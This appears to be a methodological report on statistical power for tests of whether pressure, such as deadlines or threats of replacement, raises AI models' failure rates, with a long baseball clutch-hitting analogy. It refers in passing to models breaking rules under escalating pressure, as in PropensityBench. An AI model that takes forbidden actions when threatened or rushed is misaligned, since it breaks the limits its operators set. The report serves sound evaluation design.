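Most published test sets are too small to compare low failure rates. Kaur estimated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is the same calculation as for a doubling under pressure. Power ranged from 15% for the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59% for the 2,100 questions of SafetyBench, with AdvBench at 23%. These figures correspond to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have less power. For a fall from 8% to 4%, four of the eight sets reached 80% power.

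### An exact test for small counts

The coin-toss calculation for the deadline example works for any small number of failures, as long as both conditions have the same number of trials. If all k failures occur under pressure, the two-sided P value is 2 × (1/2)^k, the chance of k tosses all landing the same way. This is 6.25% for five failures and 3.1% for six, so six failures against none is the smallest result that is significant at the 5% level.

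If the baseline condition also has failures, the pressure condition needs more.

| Baseline failures | Fewest failures under pressure for a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |

These numbers do not depend on the number of trials, provided that failures are rare and the trials are split equally between the two conditions. If a tester runs twice as many trials under pressure as without it, each failure has a two-thirds chance of occurring under pressure even if pressure has no effect. In that case, if no failures occur without pressure, it takes ten under pressure to reach significance.

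A statistically significant result can still leave the size of an effect very uncertain. With six failures under pressure and none without it, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates starts at 1.18 and has no upper limit. Pressure probably raised the rate, but the increase could be about a fifth or a hundredfold.

In the deadline example, the model failed three times in 200 trials with the deadline and once in 200 without it. The two-sided P value is 62.5%, twice the one-sided value of about 31%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two failure rates runs from 0.24 to about 158, so the data are consistent with the deadline cutting the failure rate to a quarter or raising it a hundredfold.

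With 200 trials per condition, the tester had little chance of detecting even a tripling of the failure rate. If the deadline raises the rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, the tester expects one failure without the deadline and three with it, but needs a result at least as lopsided as six to none for significance on a two-sided test. That happens in only 3.5% of such tests. A one-sided test requires only five to none, but its power is still just 8%. To reach 80% power with a two-sided test, the tester needs about 1,550 trials per condition. With 200, the test would usually detect an increase from 0.5% only if the rate rose roughly tenfold, to about 5%.

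Treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none, as people often do, can be badly misleading. Lee (2026) shows this in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* for a related problem, in which people compare answers from two models and say which they prefer. Lee drops the ties and tests whether the remaining judgments split evenly, which is the same coin-toss calculation. In one worked example, judges prefer one model 56% of the time in a pilot of 50 judgments. Detecting a preference of that size with 90% power takes about 731 judgments, more than the 500 or so that such comparisons typically collect. Lee concludes that testers should report a comparison like this as underpowered.

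Lee's procedure takes the effect size from the pilot, which is risky when the pilot is small. With 28 of 50 judgments in favour, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 70%, so the true preference may be much stronger or reversed. Pilots of rare failures are even less informative, as the interval for the deadline example shows. It is safer to plan for the smallest increase that would change the release decision.

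### Running each scenario both ways

A tester can use different scenarios for the baseline and pressure conditions, or run every scenario both with and without pressure. The second design, called pairing, prevents differences in scenario difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of pressure. It can also reduce the number of trials needed.

Each scenario in a paired test has one of four outcomes: the model fails in both conditions, in neither, only under pressure, or only in the baseline. A scenario with the same outcome in both conditions doesn't show which condition is worse, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the discordant pairs, the scenarios in which the model failed in only one condition. If pressure has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test therefore again treats the pairs as tosses of a fair coin, and the smallest significant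 result is still six to none.

Suppose a model is tested on the same 1,000 scenarios with and without pressure, and fails 10 without it and 20 with it. Whether this shows that pressure raises the failure rate depends on how many scenarios the model failed under both conditions.

| Failed in both conditions | Failed only under pressure | Failed only in the baseline | Two-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
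| 0 | 20 | 10 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5.2% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |

All three rows have the same failure rates, 1% at baseline and 2% under pressure, so a test that ignored the pairing would give a P value of 9.9% for each. In the last row, that test would miss good evidence that pressure raises the rate. The model failed ten scenarios at baseline, and it also failed eight of those under pressure. Removing those eight leaves 12 scenarios that it failed only under pressure and 2 that it failed only at baseline.

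The number of pairs a tester needs depends on b, the probability that the model fails a scenario in both conditions:

n pairs = 7.85 × [p1 + p2 − 2b − (p2 − p1)²] / (p2 − p1)²

To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the test needs the fewest pairs, about 780, if every scenario that fails in the baseline also fails under pressure. In that case b, the share of scenarios that fail in both conditions, is 1%. If half of the baseline failures recur under pressure, the test needs about 1,560 pairs. If failures in the two conditions are unrelated, b is only 0.02% and the test needs 2,316 pairs, the same as the number of trials needed per condition without pairing.

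Pairing therefore saves trials when failures cluster in particular scenarios. Suppose the model fails half the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, and pressure makes it fail every time in those same scenarios. The overall failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, and pairing gives the full saving. If the failures instead come from 10% of scenarios, where the rate rises from 10% to 20%, the model seldom fails the same scenario twice and the saving is only about 12%. Real models may be closer to the first case, because in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* most prompts never produced a failure and several always did.

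Pairing can also reduce the number of trials by a smaller share as the effect grows, because the baseline failures it can remove make up a smaller part of the total. The reduction is at most two-thirds when pressure doubles the failure rate and at most 18% when it raises the rate tenfold. Small effects, where pairing helps most, also need the most trials to detect.

In 2024, Miller recommended pairing for comparisons between language models and called it a "free" reduction in variance. Pairing reduces variance because many of the same questions are usually hard for both models. In one of his examples, the scores of two models have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. The same reasoning applies to one model tested under two conditions, where the correlation should be higher.

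Miller also published a sample-size formula for paired tests that applies to any kind of score. It separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Running each question more often reduces only the second kind. In another example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can usually detect from about 13 percentage points to 7.5. Further repeats would help little, so the tester would need more questions to detect much smaller differences.

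Miller concludes from an example with invented but plausible variances that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That is reasonable for comparing average scores, but too few for rare failures. If the baseline rate is 1%, a test with 1,000 unpaired trials per condition can reliably detect an increase only if the rate rises to about 2.7% or more. Miller's standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, which approximates poorly when there are only a handful of failures, so McNemar's exact test is the better choice for paired trials.

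Paired results are also useful for diagnosis. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the documentation for a tool that compares two runs problem by problem, warns that a new version of a model can gain on some problems and lose on others while its average score stays the same. Pressure could similarly make a model more careful about money and less careful about privacy. McNemar's test would not detect this if there were six changes in each direction, because it only tests whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. Listing the discordant scenarios might reveal the pattern, but chance also produces discordant pairs, so the tester would have to rerun those scenarios to see whether the changes persist.

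Official guidance now recommends some of these methods, though not specifically for pressure tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises choosing the number of test items by power analysis where possible and running each item several times. The guide is based on the work of the network's ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, tests of agents, or attempts to break safeguards, and most pressure tests fall into at least one of those categories.

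The document builds on a draft guide to automated benchmarks that NIST, the US standards institute, opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) is more relevant to the design of paired tests. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the second.

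The claim that pressure raises the failure rate can also refer either to the scenarios tested or to similar scenarios generally. A tester could show conclusively that a deadline raises the rate in a set of 50 scenarios by running each one thousands of times. Showing that it does so in similar scenarios generally requires many different scenarios, no matter how often each one is run.

For more complicated designs, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that estimates both how difficult each question is and how well each model performs. These regressions can handle several pressures and repeated runs at once, but they rest on more assumptions than treating each trial as a coin toss, and they can give unusable results when failures are rare. If one condition has no failures, the best-fitting ratio is infinite and the usual standard error is meaningless.

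### Searching over many pressures

Testers rarely study only one pressure. If they try ten, from deadlines to threats of replacement, and check every run for five kinds of misbehaviour, they make 50 comparisons with the baseline. If no pressure has any effect and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. Exact tests give fewer false positives when there are very few failures, but only because they have almost no power to detect a real effect.

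With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 50 tests must reach a P value of 0.1%. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.29, and the first factor in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to 17.1, so every test needs about 2.2 times as many trials. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 5,040 trials per condition, with 51 expected failures in the baseline and 102 under pressure. When the baseline has no failures, a significant result requires at least eleven failures under pressure, up from six without the correction, and a single baseline failure raises that minimum to fourteen.

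At this stricter level, the normal approximation overestimates the number of trials needed to detect very large effects. For a model that never fails without pressure, the formula requires about 17 expected failures under pressure, while an exact test requires about 14.

Ten pressures and five kinds of misbehaviour make 50 comparisons, but these can share trials. Each run can be checked for all five kinds of misbehaviour, and all ten pressures can be compared with the same baseline. That leaves eleven conditions of about 5,040 trials each, or 55,400 in total, while 50 separate comparisons would use about 504,000. Because every comparison uses the baseline, giving it more trials than any single pressure is more efficient. About 9,200 baseline trials and 4,100 for each pressure would achieve the same power with about 9% fewer trials in total.

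Applying the correction without adding trials lowers the test's power. With 2,316 trials per condition, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at the 5% level, but only a 31% chance at the 0.1% level. This may be a bad trade when the failure is dangerous, because the correction reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more real effects.

A study can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the effects it reports. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the P values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 50 tests, the threshold is 0.1% for the smallest P value, as under Bonferroni, 0.2% for the second and 1% for the tenth. The study then reports every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. This procedure is more powerful than Bonferroni when many pressures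 have real effects, but it gains almost nothing when only one does.

Testers can also reduce the number of comparisons they correct for by deciding in advance which ones matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and the way people access a model affect its answers, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to a set of primary tests. It labelled the rest exploratory and reported their P values uncorrected. This approach is sound if readers treat the exploratory results as hypotheses to test, and if testers can't move a test into the primary group after seeing its result.

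The plan that needs the fewest trials is a single primary test that combines all ten pressures and compares them with the baseline. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons and has plenty of power if most pressures have similar effects. But if one pressure doubles the failure rate and the other nine have no effect, the combined rate rises by only a tenth. Detecting an increase that small between two conditions of equal size takes about 1,650 baseline failures, or about 165,000 trials per condition at a baseline rate of 1%. The combined test therefore tests whether pressure in general makes the model less safe, but it can easily miss one especially dangerous kind.

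### Why weak tests exaggerate

A significant result from a test with little power is likely to overstate the effect. In the deadline example, the result can be significant only if the model fails at least six more times in 200 trials with the deadline than without it, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the true difference is 1 point, every significant increase overstates it at least threefold, and the average significant increase is about 3.4 points.

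In their 2014 paper *Beyond Power Calculations*, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this a Type M (magnitude) error. They also described Type S (sign) errors, in which a significant result points in the wrong direction. The size of the exaggeration depends mainly on power. The table assumes that the estimated difference follows a normal distribution and that the test is two-sided at the 5% level.

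| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |

At 10% power, about 4% of significant results also have the wrong sign. At 80%, sign errors are practically impossible.

Common test sets can be too small to reliably detect a doubled failure rate. If a tester ran AdvBench's 520 prompts with and without a pressure that raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, an exact two-sided test would need at least six extra failures to reach significance. That is an increase of 1.15 percentage points, more than twice the true increase.

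Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false. *Good and bad research practices* explains that belief in a significant result should depend on how plausible the effect was beforehand and on the power of the test. Suppose five of the 50 comparisons involve a real increase. With 20% power, the tester expects to find one of them. The other 45 comparisons will produce about 1.1 false increases at the uncorrected 5% level, so fewer than half of the reported increases are real. With 80% power, the tester expects to find four of the five, and about 78% of the reported increases are real.

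Choosing the largest of many measured effects makes the exaggeration worse. If a tester tries ten pressures and publishes the one with the largest effect, that pressure may stand out partly because of chance as well as real danger. A developer who then trains the model against that pressure and tests it again will probably see the failure rate fall, even if the training did nothing, because chance is unlikely to inflate the second result as much as the first.

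### Confirming a result with fresh trials

The remedy is to use the search to generate hypotheses, then test the best ones on new data. The tester writes down one pressure, one kind of failure and the number of trials, then runs both conditions again and analyses only the new trials. A single test needs no correction for the 50 earlier comparisons. The new estimate is also free of the selection that inflated the first, provided the tester reports it whether or not it is significant.

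Adding the new trials to the old ones would bring the bias back, since the old trials are in the analysis only because they looked alarming. The first estimate also should not determine the size of the second test. Suppose a pressure appears to raise the failure rate from 1% to 5% but really raises it to 2%. The formula gives 282 trials per condition to detect a fivefold increase. An exact test with that many trials would detect the true doubling less than a tenth of the time, so the tester would probably conclude that the original finding was a fluke.

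The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, meaning that researchers settle their methods and objectives before collecting data. Under its approach, evaluators review and approve the experiments and draft the report of results before setting up the model. Kaur recommends that laboratories also register the failure rates they intend to detect and the criteria for their decisions. *Preregistration and Transparency*, a textbook chapter, uses experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem to show why a later explanation is not enough. Bem reported an effect for only one group of stimuli, and readers could not tell whether he had predicted it or noticed it in the data.

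The new run should also use new scenarios if testers adjusted the wording of the pressure messages during the search, because that wording may happen to work only on the scenarios used to tune it. The international guidance gives the same advice for prompts in general, and suggests using 70% to 80% of the test items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final measurement. For rare failures, the number of items kept matters more than the percentage. A bank of 10,000 scenarios would leave 2,000 to 3,000 for the final test, which is about enough to detect a doubling of a 1% failure rate but far too few to detect a doubling of a 0.1% rate.

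Searching and then confirming need not take more trials than a single corrected study. Suppose one of the 50 comparisons involves a real doubling from 1% to 2%. A search with 90% power and a one-sided 5% threshold takes about 2,530 trials in each of the eleven conditions. It should produce three or four leads, most of them false. Confirming four leads with 90% power and a Bonferroni correction for four tests takes about 4,210 trials in each of up to five conditions. Together, the two stages use about 49,000 trials and have an 81% chance of finding and confirming the effect. A single study corrected for 50 tests needs about 55,400 trials for about the same chance, and its estimate would still be biased because the effect was picked from 50 comparisons.

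## Clutch hitting and the search for small pressure effects

Showing that pressure affects some models more than others takes far more trials than showing that it raises one model's failure rate. Baseball analysts have argued over the same kind of question since the 1970s. Many fans believe that certain batters are "clutch" hitters, who do better when a game is at stake. Clutch at-bats correspond to the pressure condition in a model test, and a batter's other at-bats correspond to the baseline. His pressure effect is the difference between his success rates in the two.

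The usual measure of success is batting average, the share of at-bats that end in a hit. A "point" is .001, so a batter who hits .270 in the clutch and .260 otherwise has a clutch effect of 10 points, or one percentage point.

### Cramer's test and James's objection

The argument began with a 1977 article by Dick Cramer. He measured how much each batter had contributed to his team's wins in 1969 and 1970, and called a batter clutch if he contributed more than his overall hitting would predict. A skill, unlike luck, should carry over from one season to the next. Among 122 players, those who were clutch in 1969 showed no tendency to be clutch again in 1970. Cramer concluded that clutch hitting "cannot be an important or a general phenomenon".

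Bill James, a well-known writer on baseball statistics, accepted this for about 25 years and used the same method to argue that many other supposed skills were luck. He later changed his mind, and in *Underestimating the Fog* (James, 2004) he argued that the method would have missed clutch hitters even if they existed and mattered a great deal.

James argued that a batting average over 100 or 200 at-bats contains a lot of luck. Walter Johnson hit .433 in about 100 at-bats one year and .194 the next. A clutch effect is the difference between two averages, so it contains the luck in both. Cramer compared the effects from two seasons, so his comparison contained the luck in four averages. James thought the result would be "for all practical purposes, just random numbers", whether or not clutch hitters existed.

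James used one of his own mistakes as an example. Right-handed batters as a group hit better against left-handed pitchers, and batters normally gain 25 to 30 points from facing the right kind of pitcher. In 1988 James found that the size of a batter's advantage in one season did not predict its size in the next, and concluded that individual batters did not differ. He later decided that they did, which meant his method had missed a real difference. His general rule was that "random data proves nothing", and he compared analysts to a sentry who can't see an army through the fog and reports that none is there.

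### What Cramer's test could have found

James was making a claim about statistical power, which Birnbaum (2008) calculated in *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test*, first published in 2005. He began by repeating Cramer's test with a simpler measure, using the 137 players with at least 50 clutch at-bats in both 1974 and 1975. "Clutch" meant the seventh inning or later with the batter's team tied or slightly behind. For each player and year, he subtracted the batting average in other situations from the average in the clutch.

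The correlation between the 1974 and 1975 differences was .0155, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A player who hit 110 points better in the clutch in 1974 could therefore expect to hit about 2 points better in 1975. Birnbaum ran the same test on 14 pairs of consecutive seasons between 1974 and 1990. Only one correlation was significant, and it was negative.

He then checked whether the test would have detected a real skill. He kept the players' actual numbers of at-bats, gave each player an invented clutch skill drawn from a bell curve, simulated the hits and ran the test. The table shows the share of simulations in which the test detected the skill. The last column is a further calculation that treats the 14 real seasons as independent and those shares as exact, although they come from a few dozen runs at most.

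| Spread of true clutch skill (standard deviation) | Simulated seasons with a significant result | Chance of no significant result in 14 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 11 of 14 (79%) | under 1 in a billion |
| 20 points | 12 of 28 (43%) | 0.04% |
| 15 points | 11 of 56 (20%) | 5% |
| 10 points | 5 of 56 (9%) | 27% |

At 7.5 points, only a couple of simulated seasons were significant, and the real results looked just like the simulated ones.

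Pooling the seasons gave a stronger test. A single regression on all 2,057 pairs of player-seasons gave a P value of .52. In Birnbaum's simulations, the pooled test detected a 15-point spread almost every time, but a 10-point spread in only three of 19 runs. He concluded that the real spread was almost certainly below 15 points and probably below 10. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because the pooled test would usually miss a 10-point spread.

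One detail that favours James is that 12 of the 14 correlations were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, at least 12 would be positive less than 1% of the time. Birnbaum had no explanation for the pattern, which a weak but real skill would produce. However, he noticed it only after running the tests, and the pooled regression, which uses the size of each correlation as well as its sign, detected no effect.

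### James and Birnbaum answer each other

James (2008), in *Mapping the Fog*, replied with an imaginary league in which clutch hitting did exist. Each of its 100 batters had 150 clutch at-bats and 450 others in each of two seasons. Eighty had no clutch effect, and the other 20 had effects spread evenly between −50 and +50 points. James counted a batter as consistent if his measured effect had the same sign in both seasons. Of the batters with a real effect, 62.2% were consistent, compared with 50% of the rest and 52.4% overall. There was a 35% chance that 50 or fewer of the 100 would be consistent, which would leave no sign of the effect. Significance at the 5% level would require at least 59 consistent batters, which would happen only about 11% of the time.

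James also called Birnbaum's 30-point spread massive, since the batting averages of regular players have a standard deviation of only 28 points. He accused Birnbaum of confusing "no evidence of effect" with "evidence of no effect". James argued that if someone cut Stan Musial's 1948 season into 61 samples of ten at-bats and tested each one, every test would fail to show that Musial, one of the best hitters in baseball, was above average.

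By the usual 5% standard, this example undercuts his argument. Musial hit .376 that year. A .260 hitter gets six or more hits in ten at-bats about 2% of the time, and a .376 hitter about 13%. About eight of the 61 samples should therefore reach significance, compared with one or two by chance alone. Each test is very weak, but all 61 together are strong evidence. For the same reason, Birnbaum's 14 seasons can show much more than Cramer's one pair.

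Birnbaum (2008), in *Response to "Mapping the Fog"*, pointed out that James had counted only the signs of the differences, so a batter who was one point better in both seasons counted as much as one who was 50 points better in both. When Birnbaum simulated James's distribution of skill and ran a regression on the actual differences, 11 of 56 seasons were significant, against 1.4 expected by chance. He also found that the distribution had a spread of 13 points rather than the 11 James had stated, which the algebra confirms.

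Birnbaum agreed that random-looking data alone prove nothing. They become evidence against an effect when someone has shown that the test would probably have found it. This is the better rule, and James relied on it when he built a league to see what his test would detect. But James was right that Cramer's original study, which used one pair of seasons, could not support so strong a conclusion. Even Birnbaum's regression detects the effect in a league like James's in only about a fifth of single seasons.

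### Why a difference between two rates is mostly noise

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between the people or models measured:

reliability = talent variance / (talent variance + sampling variance)

Talent variance is the square of the true spread. Sampling variance is the variation that luck alone would produce. For a batter's clutch effect, it is the sum of the sampling variances of his two averages:

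sampling variance = q(1 − q)/(clutch at-bats) + q(1 − q)/(other at-bats)

Here q is the batting average. Suppose true clutch skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and a .260 hitter has 50 clutch at-bats in a season. The talent variance is 0.010², or 0.0001. The sampling variance of his clutch average is 0.26 × 0.74/50, or about 0.0038, which is a standard deviation of about 62 points from luck alone. The reliability is about 0.025. Including the sampling variance from his 450 other at-bats lowers it to about 0.023.

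A full season's overall batting average has a reliability of about one half. The difference between a hitter's average in clutch situations and his average in other situations is less reliable. A good hitter is good in both, so subtracting one average from the other cancels most of his general ability, while the variance due to luck in the two averages adds up.

For a reliability of one half, the luck in a batter's clutch average would have to shrink to 10 points. That takes about 1,900 clutch at-bats, even if his other average is known exactly. James estimated that a player gets 50 to 75 high-pressure at-bats in a season, so reaching 1,900 would take at least 25 seasons.

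Reliability also predicts the result of Cramer's test. If skill stays the same from year to year and both seasons are equally noisy, the correlation between the two seasons equals the reliability. With 50 clutch at-bats a season, a true spread of 10 points should therefore produce a correlation of only 0.02 or 0.03. An article in Baseball Prospectus cites the analyst David Grabiner's correlation of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.07, as evidence that clutch ability does not exist. The 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.15, so the result is consistent with both a 10-point spread and no spread.

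Birnbaum's pooled test does better. With 2,057 pairs, a P value of .52 implies an estimated correlation of at most about .014, with a 95% upper bound of about .05. If his players averaged 75 clutch at-bats a season, a correlation of .05 corresponds to a spread of about 13 points. James's imaginary league has that spread, so 14 seasons of data are barely enough to rule out an effect of that size.

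Reliability also determines how much to believe an extreme result. The best estimate of a player's true effect is the group average plus the reliability times his observed distance from that average. At a reliability of 0.025, a batter who hits 100 points better in the clutch than his peers has an expected true advantage of 2.5 points. Allen Craig hit .454 with runners in scoring position (on second or third base) in 2013, and Pete Palmer and Rob Mains recount in Baseball Prospectus that he hit .216 in those situations the next year.

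### A small skill or none

Cramer returned to the question with far more data in *Clutch Hitting Revisited* (Cramer and Palmer, 2008), which used 50 years of play-by-play records and covered 897 batters with at least 3,000 plate appearances each. The spread of career clutch performance matched what chance would produce. Between consecutive seasons, the squared correlation was .002 for clutch performance and .43 for a standard measure of overall hitting.

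Cramer and Palmer called the .002 "as inconsequential as it looks", but that is the squared correlation, which looks smaller than the correlation itself, about .045 (positive or negative). A correlation of that size is statistically significant with about 1,900 pairs of seasons, and 897 long careers probably contain more than that. If the correlation is positive, it is roughly what a weak clutch-hitting skill would produce. It could also be an artifact of the measure, since Cramer and Palmer noticed that power hitters tended to score lower and suspected slight weaknesses in their method.

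Andrew Dolphin got almost the same number but concluded that batters do differ in clutch skill. In TangoTiger's *Clutch Hitting* (2004), an online discussion of Dolphin's study, he put the spread of clutch skill at 7 points of on-base average, which measures how often a batter reaches base. He expected a correlation of .04 between seasons with 150 clutch appearances each. When he simulated many seasons with no clutch skill, only 0.4% departed from the expected pattern by as much as the real data did.

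So a clutch-hitting skill may well exist, but its effect is very small. One participant in the discussion calculated that, over a season with 150 clutch appearances, a clutch hitter one standard deviation above average would reach base about one more time than an average one. Hitter type accounted for about half of the variance that Dolphin found, with power hitters reaching base less often in the clutch. Other participants suggested that these batters might be swinging for home runs on purpose, in which case the difference would reflect a change of strategy rather than nerves.

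Dolphin later wrote *The Book* with Tom Tango and Mitchel Lichtman. According to High Heat Stats' *Hitting in the Clutch* (2017), their analysis implied that any clutch tendency a player shows in one season evens out over his career. A spread of 7 points is consistent with that because it is too small to detect in any one player's record.

Cramer tested whether the same players did well twice, while Dolphin tested whether the results were more spread out than luck alone would make them. Dolphin's approach needs no second season, a difference that matters for AI tests. Ruane (2005), in *In Search of Clutch Hitting*, used the same idea on 727 careers of at least 3,000 at-bats. He simulated all of them 1,000 times with randomly chosen "clutch" at-bats. The real spread ranked 117th among the 1,001 results, equivalent to a P value of about 12%. Ruane added that the noise might still hide real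 differences.

Selection may explain the lack of variation. Newman (2013), in *Clutch Hitting in the Major Leagues*, argues that anxious or easily distracted players rarely reach the major leagues, so the players who remain hardly differ in how they handle pressure. He predicts that Cramer's test would find clutch hitters in college baseball. The same could happen with AI models. If developers retrain every model until it passes a known set of pressure tests, the released models will perform similarly on those tests but may still differ under pressures the tests didn't include.

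### Average effects in basketball and football

Whether pressure affects players on average is a separate question from whether it affects some players more than others. The average effect can be zero if pressure makes half the players better and half worse, and it can be large if pressure harms everyone equally, even though no player is a "choker" compared with the rest. The average is much easier to measure because every player's attempts contribute to the estimate.

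Free throws in basketball are well suited to measuring small effects of pressure because the shooter always stands in the same place and no one defends. Cao, Price and Stone (2010), in *Performance under Pressure in the NBA*, collected nearly 500,000 free throws from eight seasons. Only 989 of them came in the last 15 seconds with the shooter's team one to four points behind. The players who took those shots normally made 77.9% of their free throws, but they made about 72.3% of these. The drop of 5.6 percentage points is nearly four standard errors.

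For their main estimates, Cao and colleagues compared each player with his own average for the season. In the last 15 seconds, players shot free throws 8.8 percentage points worse when their team was one point behind than when the score difference was more than ten points. The version published a year later, *Performance Under Pressure in the NBA* (Cao, Price and Stone, 2011), summarises the effect as a drop of 5 to 10 percentage points in the final seconds of very close games. Cao and colleagues found no drop when the score was tied, although a free throw then has a large influence on who wins, so the link between stakes and performance is less consistent than these figures suggest.

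Fewer than 1,000 shots were enough because misses are common and the baseline is known precisely. The miss rate rose from about 22% to 28%, a relative increase of about a quarter. With a known baseline, detecting that increase with 80% power takes about 450 shots. Detecting the same relative increase from a 1% failure rate takes about 13,000 trials under pressure, even if the baseline is known exactly.

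The same data are much less informative about individuals. Players who took the late shots averaged fewer than six pressure attempts in a season. Even if players' true responses to pressure had a spread of 5 percentage points, six shots would measure one player's response with a reliability of only about 0.07. Cao and colleagues therefore grouped players by normal free-throw percentage, which they could measure well, and found that the late-game drop was 5 to 6 percentage points smaller for players whose normal percentage was 10 points higher. Toma (2017) took the same approach in *Missed Shots at the Free-Throw Line*, using more than 2 million free throws by women and men in college and professional games to look for characteristics that predict who chokes.

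AI testers can also pool trials from many models to compare small models with large ones, or models before and after a kind of safety training. These comparisons need far fewer trials per model than ranking the models does.

Cao and colleagues also found no extra choking in the playoffs, but their data contained only 67 playoff shots in the last 15 seconds by teams one to four points behind. With so few shots, even a further drop of 10 percentage points would go undetected more often than not.

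Pressure seems to affect penalty kicks in football (soccer) differently from free throws. Cao and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Thomas Dohmen of 40 seasons of the German league. Kickers from the home team converted about 2% fewer of their penalties, but neither the score nor crowd size had a significant effect. Players make about 75% of both penalties and free throws, so task difficulty does not explain the difference in results.

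However, penalties are much rarer, and very few occur at the end of a game, where the basketball effect appeared. Goalkeepers may also choke, which would hide kickers' mistakes, although Dohmen tried to avoid this by looking at shots that missed the goal. Teams choose who takes a penalty, and players who miss may stop taking them. Dohmen's result therefore does not show that footballers handle pressure better than basketball players.

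In some sports, individuals may differ clearly in how they respond to pressure. Kellogg Insight's *Performing Best When It Matters Most* reports on a study of 12 years of points at the US Open in tennis, which found that players differed "significantly and substantially" on important points. A tennis match has many points of varying importance, so each player provides far more data than a batter does in clutch situations. The baseball result does not establish that individuals in general respond to pressure alike.

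### What else changes with the pressure

Late in a close game, the opposing team brings in its best pitchers. TangoTiger found that batters' on-base percentage was 5.8 points lower in clutch situations, and that the pitchers they faced there normally allowed 5.3 points less. Better pitching therefore explained nearly all of the apparent choking. In Dolphin's data, which went further back, the pitchers differed by only about 2 points while the batters' average fell by 9, so the size of the correction for pitching depends on the period and on the definition of clutch.

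Definitions of clutch situations vary widely. Birnbaum used late innings of close games. Ruane used runners in scoring position, which reverses the problem with pitchers, because a batter in that situation often faces the weak pitcher who let the runners get on base. Palmer and Mains, in Baseball Prospectus, used how much each plate appearance could change the chance of winning. By that definition, batters in 2017 hit .256 in high-pressure appearances and .255 in others.

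The choice of outcome can matter just as much. On a sacrifice fly, the batter is out but a runner scores. Live Science's *Study Reveals Baseball's Great Clutch Hitters* describes a study of 1,075 players in which a researcher named Fuld found "overwhelming evidence" of clutch hitters when he included sacrifice flies. Ruane counted them as outs and found no such evidence. A sacrifice fly requires a runner on base, almost always on third, so counting it as a success favors batters who hit many fly balls, but only in the situations that count as clutch.

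A broad definition of pressure gives the analyst more data but weakens the measured effect. Suppose only half of the at-bats labelled clutch put real pressure on the batter. The measured effect is then half as large, so detecting it takes four times as many at-bats, but the broad definition yields only twice as many as one limited to real pressure. A tester who counts every mention of a due date as time pressure loses statistical power in the same way.

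Pressure can coincide with other changes in AI tests, just as clutch situations in baseball can coincide with better pitching. A message that threatens the model also makes the prompt longer, and it may suggest the forbidden action by mentioning it. In *PropensityBench*, the pressure messages grew more urgent while the safe tool kept failing. A model that breaks the rule after the fifth message may be reacting to the threat or to five failed attempts, and only a baseline with the same number of failures can separate the two. Running more trials without that baseline only gives a more precise estimate of their combined effect.

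To isolate the effect of pressure, a tester can give the baseline a neutral message of the same length at the same point in the task, assign the conditions at random, and use several wordings of each message. The tester should also count every run assigned to each condition. If the threat arrives at the tenth step, some runs will have ended before then, and those that remain are a selected group, like the free-throw shooters a winning team chooses in the last seconds. Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret because people probably mention deadlines more often when the work is difficult.

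### Comparing pressure effects between models

Suppose each failure rate has sampling variance v/n, where n is the number of trials in a condition. One model's pressure effect is the difference between two rates, so its variance is 2v/n. The difference between two models' effects involves four rates, so its variance is 4v/n. Measuring that difference as precisely as a single effect requires doubling n, and there are four groups of trials instead of two. Comparing two models therefore takes about four times as many trials in total as testing one, if the difference to be detected is as large in percentage points as the single effect.

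The factor was 3.3 in the example at the start of the report (31,000 trials against 9,300) because three of its four groups had the lower failure rate and so less variance. But the difference in the effect between two models is usually smaller than the effect itself. Suppose pressure raises model A's failure rate from 1% to 2% and model B's from 1% to 1.5%. It takes about 4,630 trials to show that pressure affects model A, but about 68,000 (17,000 in each of four groups) to show that it affects A more than B, nearly 15 times as many.

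The tester also has to decide beforehand whether to compare differences or ratios. If pressure raises one model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% and another's from 1% to 2%, the two models are equally sensitive by ratio, but the second is ten times as sensitive by difference. The difference matters more for expected harm, while the ratio may be a better measure of how the model responds to pressure.

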